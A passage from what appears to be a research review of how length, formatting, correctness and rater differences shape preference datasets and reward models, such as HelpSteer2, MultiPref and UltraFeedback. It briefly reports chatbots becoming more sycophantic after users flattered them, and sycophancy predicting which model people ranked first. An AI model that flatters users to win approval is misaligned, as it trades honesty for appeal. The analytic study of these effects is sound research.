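| Sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) | 2.25 | +0.50 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking (acting like a friend) | 1.11 | +0.63 | 0.7 |
| Opinionatedness | Not significant | −0.11 | – |

Specificity, sycophancy and relationship-seeking all tend to be higher in longer answers, so their weights would probably be larger if the regression left out length. Even with length held constant, all three predict which model people ranked first.

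Opinionatedness has no effect when people rate answers, but when they rank them, each extra point raises an answer's odds of being ranked first by about 7%. In the original PRISM data, both refusing to give an opinion and giving a definitive one lowered an answer's chance of winning. If people prefer something in between, a regression that fits a straight line from hedging to firm opinions could easily show almost no effect.

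These weights come from whole conversations, so they may partly reflect how users' opinions of a model affected its answers. Kirk and colleagues found that when users became more flattering, the model tended to become more sycophantic in its next answer, so people who already liked a model may have received more flattery from it. Users' reactions couldn't have affected the lengths of the opening answers, because the models wrote those first.

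Participants ranked their highest-rated model first only 69% of the time, even though they were judging the same conversations. Some differences between datasets could therefore arise just because one asked for scores and the other for a choice.

Preferences learned from PRISM also transfer less well to other people and other answers. Eldagla and colleagues started from a general-purpose reward model and fitted a single set of preferences for all raters in each dataset. In Community Alignment, the general model picked the answer the rater preferred in 63.6% of held-out comparisons, and fitting preferences to that dataset raised this to 70.5%. Preferences fitted to PRISM did worse there than the general model.

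### How much individual raters differ

Community Alignment's annotators disagree about paragraphs, which the single weight of −48 points doesn't show. Movva and colleagues gave each annotator their own weight and assumed that these weights follow a bell curve. The average is −0.37 in log-odds per SD of the attribute, and the standard deviation between annotators is 0.42. Zero is therefore 0.37/0.42 = 0.88 standard deviations above the average, so just under a fifth of the annotators should have a positive weight, which is close to the 18% that Movva and colleagues give as the share that prefers paragraphs.

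No other attribute divides the annotators nearly as much. For sustainability, the average is −0.28 and the standard deviation is 0.22, which implies that about 10% favour the answer that emphasises it. For practical suggestions, the figures are 0.39 and 0.22, so only about 4% would prefer an ethical or social critique. When the researchers split the most active annotators into two halves and repeated the analysis, the order of the attributes by divisiveness was similar, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

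Some of this disagreement is associated with demographics. The weight raters give to paragraphs versus lists varies significantly with age, education and gender. The weight they give to a related attribute, whether a requested text is written as plain prose or as an outline or template, varies with country. A dataset with older or less educated raters could therefore have a different average weight for lists, even with the same prompts and answers.

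Eldagla and colleagues looked for individual differences in a more general way and found almost none that helped prediction. In their model, the score that user u gives an answer is

score = e · V(w + δ_u)

Here e is the answer's embedding, V is a small set of directions in the embedding space, w is the shared weight on each direction, and δ_u is user u's departure from it. In Community Alignment, removing the personal departures after fitting changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Personal weights didn't reliably help in PRISM either.

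This is consistent with the 18%. The two answers differ in their use of paragraphs or lists in only 16% of pairs, so if 18% of annotators have the opposite preference, the shared weight favours the wrong answer in about 0.18 × 0.16 ≈ 3% of judgements. In many of those, another attribute will decide the choice anyway. When Movva and colleagues gave each active annotator a personal weight for this attribute, using 16 of the annotator's conversations, their measure of predictive accuracy improved by up to 1.1%.

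Eldagla and colleagues also checked whether their method could have missed large differences. They altered PRISM's data so that two groups of users had opposite tastes, and the method then predicted 83% of held-out choices, up from 54%. It could still miss weaker or more complicated differences, and the model had little to learn from in PRISM, where the median user had only 15 held-out pairs.

How a team recruits its raters can matter too. Community Alignment added a second wave of annotators to include more people with less education, and nearly all its annotators with at most secondary education came from this wave. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models predicted this group's choices noticeably worse when trained without the group's data. The group didn't differ from the other annotators in English proficiency or topics discussed. Because education and recruitment wave almost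 coincide, the data can't show whether these annotators had different tastes or something else changed between the waves.

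## HelpSteer and MultiPref: the same answers under different scales and raters

PRISM and Community Alignment differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate a single cause. HelpSteer2 and MultiPref allow cleaner tests because each contains several kinds of judgement on the same pairs of answers. HelpSteer2's annotators both graded the answers and chose between them. In MultiPref, experts, non-experts and a language model judged the same pairs. If an attribute's weight differs between these judgements, the prompts and the response pool can't explain the difference.

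### Five grades for each answer

Nvidia built *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) to train reward models. About 1,000 US annotators graded two answers to each of 10,681 prompts. Nearly all the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users share their conversations. The researchers removed prompts that contained code or weren't in English because they didn't expect the annotators to judge them well.

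At least three people graded each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the researchers kept the three sets of grades that agreed most. In total they discarded about half of all annotations, so the final scores leave out much of the disagreement between graders.

The table shows how strongly helpfulness correlates with the other grades and with the actual length of the answer. It also gives the figures for the first HelpSteer, where only one person graded each answer.

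| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

In HelpSteer2, the squared correlations show that correctness accounts for 89% of the variation in helpfulness and length for less than 1%. No arena has published comparable figures. At first sight, they suggest that correctness matters far more than length.

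But the same people graded helpfulness and correctness, one after the other, so someone who misses a factual error will probably give the answer high grades for both. A rough calculation suggests that this happened. Agreement between two annotators on helpfulness is 0.79, measured with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more. If we treat that as the reliability of one grade, an average of three has a reliability of 3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) ≈ 0.92. If annotators' errors on the two grades were unrelated, the averages couldn't correlate much above 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. The observed correlation is 0.94. It therefore describes how helpful people find an answer that they *believe* to be correct.

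The correlations also compare answers to different prompts, whereas attribute weights compare answers to the same prompt. If every answer to some hard prompts is both wrong and unhelpful, those prompts raise the correlation without showing how people choose between answers.

The correlation for verbosity fell from 0.26 in HelpSteer to 0.06 in HelpSteer2, and Wang and colleagues conclude that verbosity influenced HelpSteer2's annotators less. That may be true, but the annotators, prompts and answers all changed between the two datasets. HelpSteer used business tasks such as summarising a document, and its answers all came from a single model and averaged 497 characters. HelpSteer2's answers came from several generations of Nvidia models, another company's model and human writers, and averaged 1,493 characters.

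The longer answers could explain much of the change. Multiplying each correlation by the ratio of the standard deviations of helpfulness and length shows that 500 extra characters go with 0.22 more points of helpfulness in HelpSteer but only 0.05 in HelpSteer2. This fits the French votes in Compar:IA, where extra length helped short answers far more than long ones.

Nvidia also generated some of HelpSteer2's answers by setting attributes such as verbosity to random levels. This weakens the usual link between long answers and strong chatbots, so the response pool may explain part of the low correlation.

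### Grades and direct comparisons of the same pairs

After grading both answers, the annotators chose the better one. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) published these choices a few months after the grades. Annotators could call either answer slightly better, better or much better, and had to write down their reasons. They couldn't declare a tie, though they could reject both answers as invalid. The researchers averaged the three most similar choices for each pair and rounded the result. The rounded score was zero for 22% of pairs, in which annotators had preferred different answers.

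The overall preference has a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness grades. When annotators strongly preferred one answer, the grades differed by 3 or 4 points 93.4% of the time. The main disagreements are in close pairs. About 27% of pairs have equal helpfulness grades, but annotators still preferred one answer in 45.5% of these. In another 7.4% of all pairs, the grades differ but annotators had no overall preference. The grades and preferences therefore disagree in at least 0.27 × 0.455 + 0.074 ≈ 20% of pairs. This figure excludes pairs where annotators preferred the answer with the lower grade, but there can't be many, given the correlation of 0.90.

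This is probably about as much agreement as one can hope for, because the same people gave both judgements in one sitting. Anyone who has just graded one answer 4 and the other 2 will feel some pressure to be consistent. The researchers also had them grade the two answers one after the other so that the grades would reflect the difference between them, which made the grades partly comparisons already.

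Nvidia also tested whether a reward model learns the same things from grades as from comparisons. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, a reward model trained only on helpfulness grades picked the better one 93.0% of the time. One trained on the comparisons scored 91.5%, or 92.7% when training gave strong preferences more weight. Training on the grades and then on the comparisons raised the score to 93.7%. So a reward model can learn most of the same things from either kind of judgement, provided the comparisons record how strong each preference was.

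### What the annotators were told to value

The correlation of 0.90 is for overall helpfulness. Understanding what length and correctness contribute to the comparisons requires looking at the instructions and the annotators' reasons.

Nvidia's instructions ranked following the user's request first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Annotators were to search the internet when unsure of a fact, prefer an answer that admits uncertainty when a question has no definite answer, and penalise unnecessary length. If two answers were otherwise equal, the shorter one should win. Longer answers could still win on other criteria. One worked example favours a longer explanation of photosynthesis over a shorter one because it has better formatting and more facts.

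The high weight for correctness in HelpSteer2 therefore partly reflects annotators following their instructions. The rule about uncertainty would also counteract the penalty for uncertain answers that Movva and colleagues found in Anthropic HH, so the two datasets could show different effects of uncertainty even with the same annotators.

To analyse the written reasons, Nvidia had a language model check one justification for each of 6,618 pairs against a list of topics.

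| Topic | Share of justifications that mention it |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness or understanding | 77.5% |
| Correctness or completeness | 61.4% |
| Coherence or clarity | 30.3% |
| Verbosity or succinctness | 23.6% |
| Complexity or simplicity | 8.0% |

Correctness comes up more than twice as often as verbosity, but the category includes completeness, and the instructions also count an incomplete answer as less correct. Using narrower topics, the language model identified informativeness in 63.7% of the justifications and truthfulness in only 16.0%. Much of what HelpSteer2 calls correctness may be the amount of relevant information in an answer. More information usually takes more words, so correctness is harder to contrast with length.

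Annotators cited a friendly, funny, persuasive or similar tone in only 5.9% of their justifications, and agreement with the user or imitation of the user's style in 1.4%. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the instructions kept annotators focused on substance. But people who have just read that correctness matters most are unlikely to write that they chose the friendlier answer, even if its friendliness swayed them. Regressing the comparisons on the differences in length, tone and the five grades would be a better test, and anyone can run it because Nvidia has published the data.

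### An earlier test with far more disagreement

Agreement was much lower in an older study than in HelpSteer2. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single answers and, independently, choices between two answers, with "equal" as a third option. All the answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. The researchers then converted each pair of ratings into a choice, so that ratings of 5 and 4 counted as a preference for the first answer. The converted choice differed from the direct choice in 58% of 500 human comparisons and 59.4% of about 42,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5.

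The question format can't explain all of this disagreement. In a separate check, a fourth person's choice matched the verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting half credit when exactly one side said "equal". People who agree this little on the same question will also disagree a lot when the question changes. Ties add to the disagreement because human raters gave many answers the maximum score of 7, and two answers with a 7 each count as equal even if the rater would have preferred one of them. Bansal and colleagues also found that people saw less difference between the answers in the inconsistent pairs than in the consistent ones.

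When the researchers read individual cases, they found that annotators rated denser answers higher but favoured accuracy when they compared two answers directly, which suggests that the format does have a real effect. If that holds generally, correctness should carry more weight in comparison datasets than in rating datasets. That would make sense, because readers who see two answers contradict each other can tell that at least one is wrong. HelpSteer2 can't confirm this, because its annotators saw both answers before they finished grading.

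When chatbots used reward models to pick their best answers, their improvement over the original chatbot depended on how people judged the answers. When people compared answers, the improvement was 11.2 percentage points with a reward model trained on comparisons and 5.3 with one trained on ratings. When people rated answers, the improvements were 4 and 5 points respectively, so training on comparisons no longer had an advantage. However, the training labels came from GPT-3.5, and the human evaluation was small.

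Length hardly mattered in either case. Preferred and rejected answers had about the same average length in the direct comparisons, but answers were limited to 128 tokens, so their lengths had little room to differ.

PRISM-X falls between the two datasets, since its participants ranked their highest-rated model first 69% of the time. The three percentages measure different things, but together they suggest that the format matters mostly when two answers are close and that careful annotation removes much of the disagreement.

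### Experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo

MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of answers to 5,323 prompts. Two experts and two ordinary crowdworkers, from a pool of 227 people, answered the same question about each pair. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), which used the dataset to train reward models, an expert is someone with a graduate degree in the relevant field. The raters also gave separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. About 26% of the judgements are ties.

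GPT-4 Turbo also judged every pair. Findeis and colleagues split the human judgements into two sets from experts and two from non-experts, each with one judgement per pair. They then calculated the strength of each trait, which is agreement beyond chance multiplied by how often the trait separates the answers. These are the five traits on which the raters differed most.

| Trait | Experts, set 1 | Experts, set 2 | Non-experts, set 1 | Non-experts, set 2 | GPT-4 Turbo |
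|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More concise | −0.26 | −0.27 | −0.31 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More formal language | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The effects have the same signs and the traits rank in the same order for all raters, but the sizes of the effects differ. The effect of verbosity has a strength of about 0.31 for experts and 0.37 for non-experts, and the 95% intervals of the two groups don't overlap. The two sets within each group differ by at most 0.02, so the gap between groups isn't just chance.

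The gap between experts and crowdworkers is still small, at about three comparisons in a hundred. If one answer in every pair were clearly more verbose, experts with graduate degrees would choose it 65.5% of the time (a strength of 0.31) and crowdworkers would choose it 68.5% of the time (0.37). The difference between datasets can be much larger. In general Chatbot Arena votes, the strength for verbosity is 0.16.

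Four of the five strengths in the table are 12% to 16% smaller for experts than for non-experts. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may follow simpler rules than experts, and GPT-4 Turbo simpler rules still. Experts might, for instance, notice when a long answer is wrong. But such a uniform reduction would also appear if experts were simply less consistent, perhaps because difficult questions in their own field gave them more to weigh up. If experts relied much more on correctness, the strength for factual correctness should also differ greatly between the groups. It isn't in the table, so the raters differ on it by 0.06 at most. This is only weak evidence against the first explanation, because a language model was used to judge which answer was more correct, and it may miss errors that experts catch.

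GPT-4 Turbo differs from the non-experts in more than consistency. Its strength for verbosity is almost the same as theirs, but it is about a quarter higher for bold and italics and a third higher for formal language. A dataset labelled by GPT-4 Turbo would therefore exaggerate some human preferences more than others. Part of the difference may come from the measurement, since another language model identified the traits, and the two models may share an idea of what formal language is.

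### How often the longer answer wins

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, counted how often MultiPref raters preferred the longer answer when the two lengths clearly differed. They were developing a training method that keeps chatbots from learning preferences that raters share, and first needed to measure those preferences.

Excluding ties left 30,847 individual judgements. In 58.7% of them, one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. The longer answer won 73% of those judgements, or about 2.7 wins for every loss (log-odds of 0.99).

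The threshold of 1.5 is arbitrary, so Ferrara and colleagues repeated the calculation with others. The estimates range only from 0.91 to 1.05, which they call stable. But the groups overlap, because an answer three times as long as the other passes every threshold. Subtracting each group from the next larger one gives approximate win rates for separate ranges of length ratio.

| Length ratio | Share of judgements | Longer answer wins |
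|---|---|---|
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 14% | 65% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 19% | 71% |
| 2 to 3 | 19% | 74% |
| 3 or more | 21% | 74% |

A longer answer's advantage grows until the answer is about twice as long as its rival, then levels off. The figure of 2.7 to 1 therefore summarizes large gaps well but is too high for small ones. LMSYS's relative scale also levels off when one answer is much longer, but a regression that gave every extra word the same value would fit these votes badly.

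Formatting has nearly the same effect. When only one answer contains Markdown, that answer wins with log-odds of 0.98, again about 2.7 to 1. Yet verbosity has about twice the strength of bold and italics in MultiPref. Much of that difference comes from the responses being compared, since only 26.4% of the judgements pair an answer that has Markdown with one that doesn't. Neither estimate controls for the other attribute.

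A win rate of 73% also includes everything else that longer answers do better. Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes alone can't separate the two. In their model, the log-odds that rater k prefers answer A to answer B are

q_A − q_B + θ_k (L_A − L_B)

where q is the quality of an answer, L is 1 for a long answer and 0 otherwise, and θ_k is the rater's bias towards long answers. Adding 0.5 to the quality of every long answer and subtracting 0.5 from every rater's bias leaves all the predictions unchanged. The votes can show that one rater likes length more than another does, but not whether raters as a group overvalue it or long answers really are better. Someone has to decide that from other evidence, such as an independent check of correctness.

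When the researchers trained language models on the votes with this bias as an extra parameter, its value ended up between 0.61 and 0.81 (odds of 1.8 to 2.2), depending on the model, instead of 0.99. In these models, the rest counts as an effect of the answers' content, but the researchers proved that this split depends on how the training started and proceeded as well as on the votes.

Ordinary training on the same votes lengthened one small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens. Its use of Markdown rose too little to distinguish from chance, although raters favoured Markdown as strongly as length. An attribute's weight in the votes is therefore a poor guide to how much training on them will change that attribute in a chatbot's answers.

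### Whether asking about correctness changes the choice

HelpSteer2's annotators graded correctness before they compared the answers, and MultiPref's raters judged truthfulness separately. Such questions could make people check facts they would otherwise have skipped, which would give correctness more weight in their overall choice and perhaps give length less.

If so, the effect isn't strong enough to give the two datasets similar length weights. In MultiPref, the longer answer wins about 66% of all untied judgements, even assuming that length made no difference in pairs with a length ratio below 1.25. In HelpSteer2, the correlation of 0.08 between length and helpfulness implies that the longer answer gets the higher grade only about 53% of the time, if the scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is the same within pairs. Raters assess correctness under both protocols, so something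 else must explain the gap. Possible explanations are HelpSteer2's warning against padding and its partly randomised answer styles.

MultiPref could at least show how much perceived truthfulness matters compared with length. With four raters per pair, a regression can predict the non-experts' overall choices from the experts' verdicts on truthfulness. This is better than taking both from the same rater, because someone who already likes an answer may also call it more truthful. Using separate raters removes the influence of one person's mood or first impression, but not of errors that experts and non-experts share.

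These datasets can't show whether asking the extra questions changes raters' overall preferences, because every rater answered them. Measuring that effect would require randomly assigning some raters to give only an overall preference and others to judge correctness first, using the same pairs of answers for both groups.

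## UltraFeedback and other datasets labelled by machine or answer key

MultiPref includes judgments from both people and GPT-4 Turbo. UltraFeedback, which developers used to train open chatbots such as Zephyr, contains no human choices. GPT-4 scored every answer, and researchers later turned the scores into preference pairs. In some other datasets, the preferred answer is the one that matches an answer key. Length and formatting also have weights in these datasets, but the weights describe what a language model scores highly or what correct answers happen to look like.

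### How GPT-4 scored the answers

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) took 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, the site that also supplied most of HelpSteer2's prompts. Smaller sets contain questions that involve common misconceptions or false premises, where a confident answer can easily be wrong.

Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt. The pool ranged from early chatbots such as Alpaca-7B to GPT-4. It included several sizes of the same model family so that one style of writing would appear in both good and bad answers. This weakens the link between a family's style and the quality of its answers, but not the link between length and quality if the larger models in a family also write more.

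Each model also received a randomly chosen principle. One principle was to use phrases such as "I guess" when unsure, and another was to end the answer with its confidence as a percentage. UltraFeedback's answers therefore probably vary more in expressed uncertainty than the same models' ordinary answers would, which makes a preference about uncertainty easier to measure.

GPT-4 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For each criterion, it received all four answers together with a description of every score, and it had to give reasons for its scores. Separately, it received one answer at a time, wrote a critique and gave an overall score from 1 to 10.

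The scoring instructions can reward length without mentioning it. In an example that Cui and colleagues print, a user asks for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. These are GPT-4's scores for instruction-following:

| Model that wrote the answer | Words (approximate) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | 46 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 4 |
| UltraLM-13B | 190 | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 285 | 5 |

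GPT-4 marked down the two shorter answers for lacking detail, although the user hadn't asked for any. Cui and colleagues present this as accurate criticism. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but a regression on scores like these would find a preference for length even in the grade for following instructions. GPT-4 scored two weaker models above itself, so it didn't favour its own writing here.

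### From scores to pairs

To train their main reward model, Cui and colleagues averaged each answer's four scores and compared the averages. With four answers per prompt, there were 383,802 possible pairs. They used 340,025, and the rest were presumably ties.

Averaging the four scores gives truthfulness a quarter of the weight. Suppose a detailed but false answer gets 5 for instruction-following, 2 for truthfulness, 4 for honesty and 5 for helpfulness, while a brief, correct one gets 4, 5, 4 and 2. The false answer wins by 4.0 to 3.75. If truthfulness counted twice, the correct answer would win by 4.0 to 3.6. In practice, correctness probably counts for more than a quarter, because a mistake can also lower the helpfulness score.

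Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the averaged aspect scores and another on the overall scores, each mixed with the same human data. The two models predicted human choices about equally well in three datasets, but in WebGPT the model trained on averaged scores was right 65.2% of the time and the other 62.0%. Cui and colleagues suggest that scoring aspects separately gives a more precise assessment, or that scoring four answers together keeps GPT-4's standards consistent.

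Most people who train on UltraFeedback use neither set of 340,025 pairs. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) made one pair per prompt for direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It labelled the answer with the highest average score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. Always rejecting the worst answer would have made the pairs less varied and too easy. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still used this version, and described a training set of 61,100 pairs.

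How the rejected answer is chosen changes the apparent effect of length, even though the scores stay the same. Suppose that, among the answers to a prompt, scores and lengths follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.3. The longer answer then wins about 60% of all pairs. It wins 62% if each pair contains the best answer and a random other one, and 67% if each pair contains the best and the worst. The same effect probably enlarges PRISM's weights.

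Each Zephyr pair also includes the top-scoring answer, so the pairs don't record how GPT-4 ranked the other three against each other. The chosen answers come disproportionately from the strongest models, and Cui and colleagues report that the GPT models had the highest average scores on all four aspects. The formatting and tone typical of those models will therefore look preferred unless the regression accounts for which model wrote each answer.

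Some labels are wrong. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, found hundreds of answers with an overall score of 10 and a highly negative critique, and it saw the same mismatch in Zephyr's pairs. This suggests that Zephyr's published pairs relied on the overall score, although Tunstall and colleagues describe choosing by the average. These errors probably have little effect on attribute weights. If 2,000 of the 61,100 labels were reversed, an attribute that should win 70% of the time would still win 69%.

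### Length and information

Early studies of AI judges found that GPT-4 preferred longer answers, and many researchers called this a length bias. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested what caused this preference. They used a November 2023 version of GPT-4 to write and judge answers to 805 prompts.

An answer repeated three times lost to the original more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also did much worse than ordinary ones. But answers won more often when the prompt asked for thorough coverage, and less often when it asked for brevity. Asking GPT-4 for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%.

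GPT-4 was therefore mostly rewarding additional information rather than additional words. A regression that includes only length can't separate the two effects. GPT-4's preferences can still differ from people's, because people don't always want more information. When a prompt asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose a very long discussion, while human judges chose a shorter one.

None of this evidence measures how often the longer answer wins in UltraFeedback itself. The closest comparison with human labels is MultiPref, where GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured verbosity about as much as non-experts' labels did, but favoured bold text and formal language more than theirs.

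Newer judges give length a modest weight once a regression includes many other attributes. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 language models judge 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 datasets. Each model gave an overall verdict and also compared the answers on 87 attributes, one at a time and in both orders. The researchers kept a comparison only if the model picked the same answer both times. For each model, they then fitted a regression that predicted its overall verdicts from its attribute comparisons.

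Ignoring signs, final-answer correctness has 3.9 times the average attribute's weight, verbosity 0.8 times and formatting 0.4 times. These figures probably understate the total effect of length, because attributes such as depth, completeness and level of detail account for part of it. They may also overstate the effect of correctness, for the same reason that HelpSteer2's grades may.

### Nectar and PPE Best-of-K

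Cao and colleagues also used the attribute comparisons to examine the datasets' own labels. For each attribute, they calculated how often the answer with more of it was labelled the winner, and took the median over the judging models. Nine of the 17 datasets were labelled by humans, two (Nectar and UltraFeedback) were labelled by language models, and the other six are benchmarks whose creators fixed the right choice in advance.

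The answer that the models rated as more correct matched the label more than half the time in all 17 datasets. The associations between style and the label were far less consistent, as two of the datasets show.

| | Nectar | PPE Best-of-K |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the label | A language model's preference | A benchmark's answer key |
| More verbose answer matches the label | 79% | 27% |
| More concise answer matches the label | 34% | 78% |

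The effect of formatting also reverses between datasets. Cao and colleagues sampled about 2,500 pairs from each, so chance can't explain gaps this large. They attribute the reversals both to what the labels mean and to how the pairs were built.

Nectar's labels record which answer a language model preferred. If that model favours more informative answers, as GPT-4 did in Hu and colleagues' experiments, longer answers will often win. They will win even more often if the stronger chatbots in the response pool also write longer answers.

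PPE Best-of-K labels the answer that passed a check, not the one someone preferred. The 27% therefore means that when one answer was noticeably more verbose, the shorter one was correct 73% of the time. The name suggests that the competing answers are one chatbot's repeated attempts at the same question. If so, the longer attempt may often be the one in which the chatbot made a mistake, and longer answers lose their usual advantage of coming from stronger chatbots. This is a real case of the sign change in the invented example of the three response pools.

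Researchers can also create such an association by design. RM-Bench, another of the benchmarks, contains right and wrong answers written in several styles. In the pairs that Cao and colleagues sampled, the right answer was always in the plainest style and the wrong one in the most elaborate, so the plainer answer was nearly always the right one.

Cao and colleagues kept the models' attribute comparisons unchanged but learned new attribute weights for each dataset from its own labels. This raised average agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0%, a gain of 5.5 percentage points. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 4.0 points, which implies a gain of about 29 points on RM-Bench alone. A model trained on RM-Bench's pairs could learn to prefer short, plain text without learning to judge correctness.

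The effect of correctness has a consistent sign, but that sign means different things in different datasets. Where an answer key sets the label, a figure above 50% shows that the judging models identify correct answers better than chance. In a human-labelled dataset, it shows that people tend to choose the answers that language models rate as correct. They may do so because they value correctness, or because the same confident explanation influences both their choices and the models' ratings.

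With all the datasets pooled, the more correct answer matches the label 78.8% of the time and the more verbose one 58.7%. But the models could consistently tell the answers apart on correctness in only 35% of pairs, and on verbosity in 65%. On the strength scale of Findeis and colleagues, correctness therefore scores about 0.20 and verbosity 0.11. The pool also mixes preferences with answer keys, so neither score measures people's tastes.

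The more concise answer also matches the label slightly more than half the time in the pooled data (54.7%). Verbosity and conciseness aren't exact opposites in these comparisons, since an answer can be long without wasting words, and their figures come from partly different pairs.

### How much the labelling model matters

Another judge might have labelled UltraFeedback differently. In 482 of the 2,500 UltraFeedback pairs in Cao and colleagues' sample, at least a third of the models that gave a clear verdict disagreed with the majority.

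The models disagree partly because they weight the same qualities differently. When two models chose different winners, they still agreed on which answer was more verbose in 92.5% of the comparisons that both could make consistently, but they agreed on which final answer was correct only 66.0% of the time. AI labels are therefore more dependable for estimating the weight of length than the weight of correctness.

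Cao and colleagues gave every model the same attribute comparisons, but the weights that best explained the verdicts differed between models. Across the 19 models in this analysis, the average correlation between two models' weights was 0.58. Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy more heavily than correctness, while its successor Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions more heavily than correctness. Mistral-Small-24B's largest positive weight was on formatting, although an extra system prompt may have influenced that model. A team that replaced its AI labeller would therefore change its dataset's attribute weights, even if it kept every prompt and answer.

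The labels also depend on which values the judge applies. *Helpful or Safe?* used other reward models to score 500 random UltraFeedback pairs. Two general-purpose models agreed with the existing labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, but a model trained to judge safety agreed only 45.2% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%, so the labels are mostly unrelated to the safety score and only slightly opposed to it. Most pairs may not involve safety, since Cui and colleagues didn't deliberately include safety-related conversations.

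### How well AI labels stand in for human choices

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that a chatbot trained on UltraFeedback copies stronger models instead of learning directly from human feedback. GPT-4's labels can still be useful evidence about human preferences if GPT-4 and people usually choose the same answers.

Cui and colleagues asked three students to judge 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with a single student about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among win, tie and loss. Two students agreed with each other only 55% to 58% of the time. GPT-4 matched the students' majority verdict in 68.6% of cases.

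By this measure, GPT-4 can stand in for a student as well as another student can. But GPT-4's quirks affect every label in UltraFeedback, whereas a majority vote cancels individual quirks. Good average agreement can also hide large differences between types of prompt. Cui and colleagues compared how often chatbots trained with UltraFeedback had won on the 266 pairs where at least two students agreed.

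| Source of the prompts | Wins according to GPT-4 | Wins according to students |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 83.9% | 78.5% |
| Evol-Instruct | 57.1% | 68.1% |
| UltraChat | 61.0% | 46.3% |
| Average | 67.3% | 64.3% |

The averages are only 3 points apart because GPT-4 was harsher than the students on one set of prompts and more generous on the others. Each set has fewer than 100 pairs, so chance may explain some of these differences.

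GPT-4 and the students also disagreed about coding, mathematics and logic. An expert worked out the right answers and reached verdicts close to the students', while GPT-4 had recorded fewer ties and more losses. This evidence is weak, because the expert's percentages are consistent with a sample of only 19 questions, but it suggests that GPT-4's labels from 2023 were less reliable where correctness is easiest to define.

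A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback predicted 66.7% of the human choices in Anthropic's helpfulness data, 66.8% in a dataset of summaries, 68.4% in a collection of preferences from online communities and 65.1% in WebGPT. When Cui and colleagues added human preferences from the first three datasets to the training data, accuracy on those three rose to between 71.0% and 74.0%. Accuracy on WebGPT, which was not in the training data, barely changed, at 65.2%. The human data thus contained preferences not reflected in GPT-4's scores, but training on them did not help to predict the choices in WebGPT.

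## Correctness against length and style: planted errors, clinical answers and reversed length

Measuring the effect of correctness on preference requires knowing both which answer is right and which one people prefer. Answer keys provide only the first, and Arena votes only the second. HelpSteer2 includes correctness grades, but they aren't independent of the preferences because the same annotators gave both. Cao and colleagues found a consistent effect of correctness across 17 datasets, but they relied on language models to judge which answers were correct.

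To weigh correctness against length, researchers need to know which answer is better without relying on the vote. Some have planted errors in answers, and others have asked doctors to rate safety as well as vote. In a study of legal work, researchers instead changed the length so that the weaker answer was the longer one.

### Answers with planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, chose 40 questions that need no special expertise. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a correct answer of about 100 words and five flawed ones, with either factual errors of varying severity or language mistakes. It also wrote a shorter version of each, about 50 words long. Wu and Aji checked every answer by hand and edited those that did not follow the instructions.

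Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. Major errors were obvious. For example, one answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mix of flute-playing and yoga.

On Mechanical Turk, 377 US crowdworkers made 5,280 comparisons, which covered every pair of versions in both orders. Another 20 people, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged 200 of these comparisons. They were required to have a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but not to know the subject. GPT-4 and Claude-1 also acted as judges.

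Wu and Aji report Elo ratings, where a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1, as on the arena scale. The table converts each gap into the share of comparisons that the correct 100-word answer should win against that rival, counting a tie as half a win.

| Rival of the correct 100-word answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% | 60% | 58% |
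| About three minor factual errors | 58% | 69% | 83% | 69% |
| About three major factual errors | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
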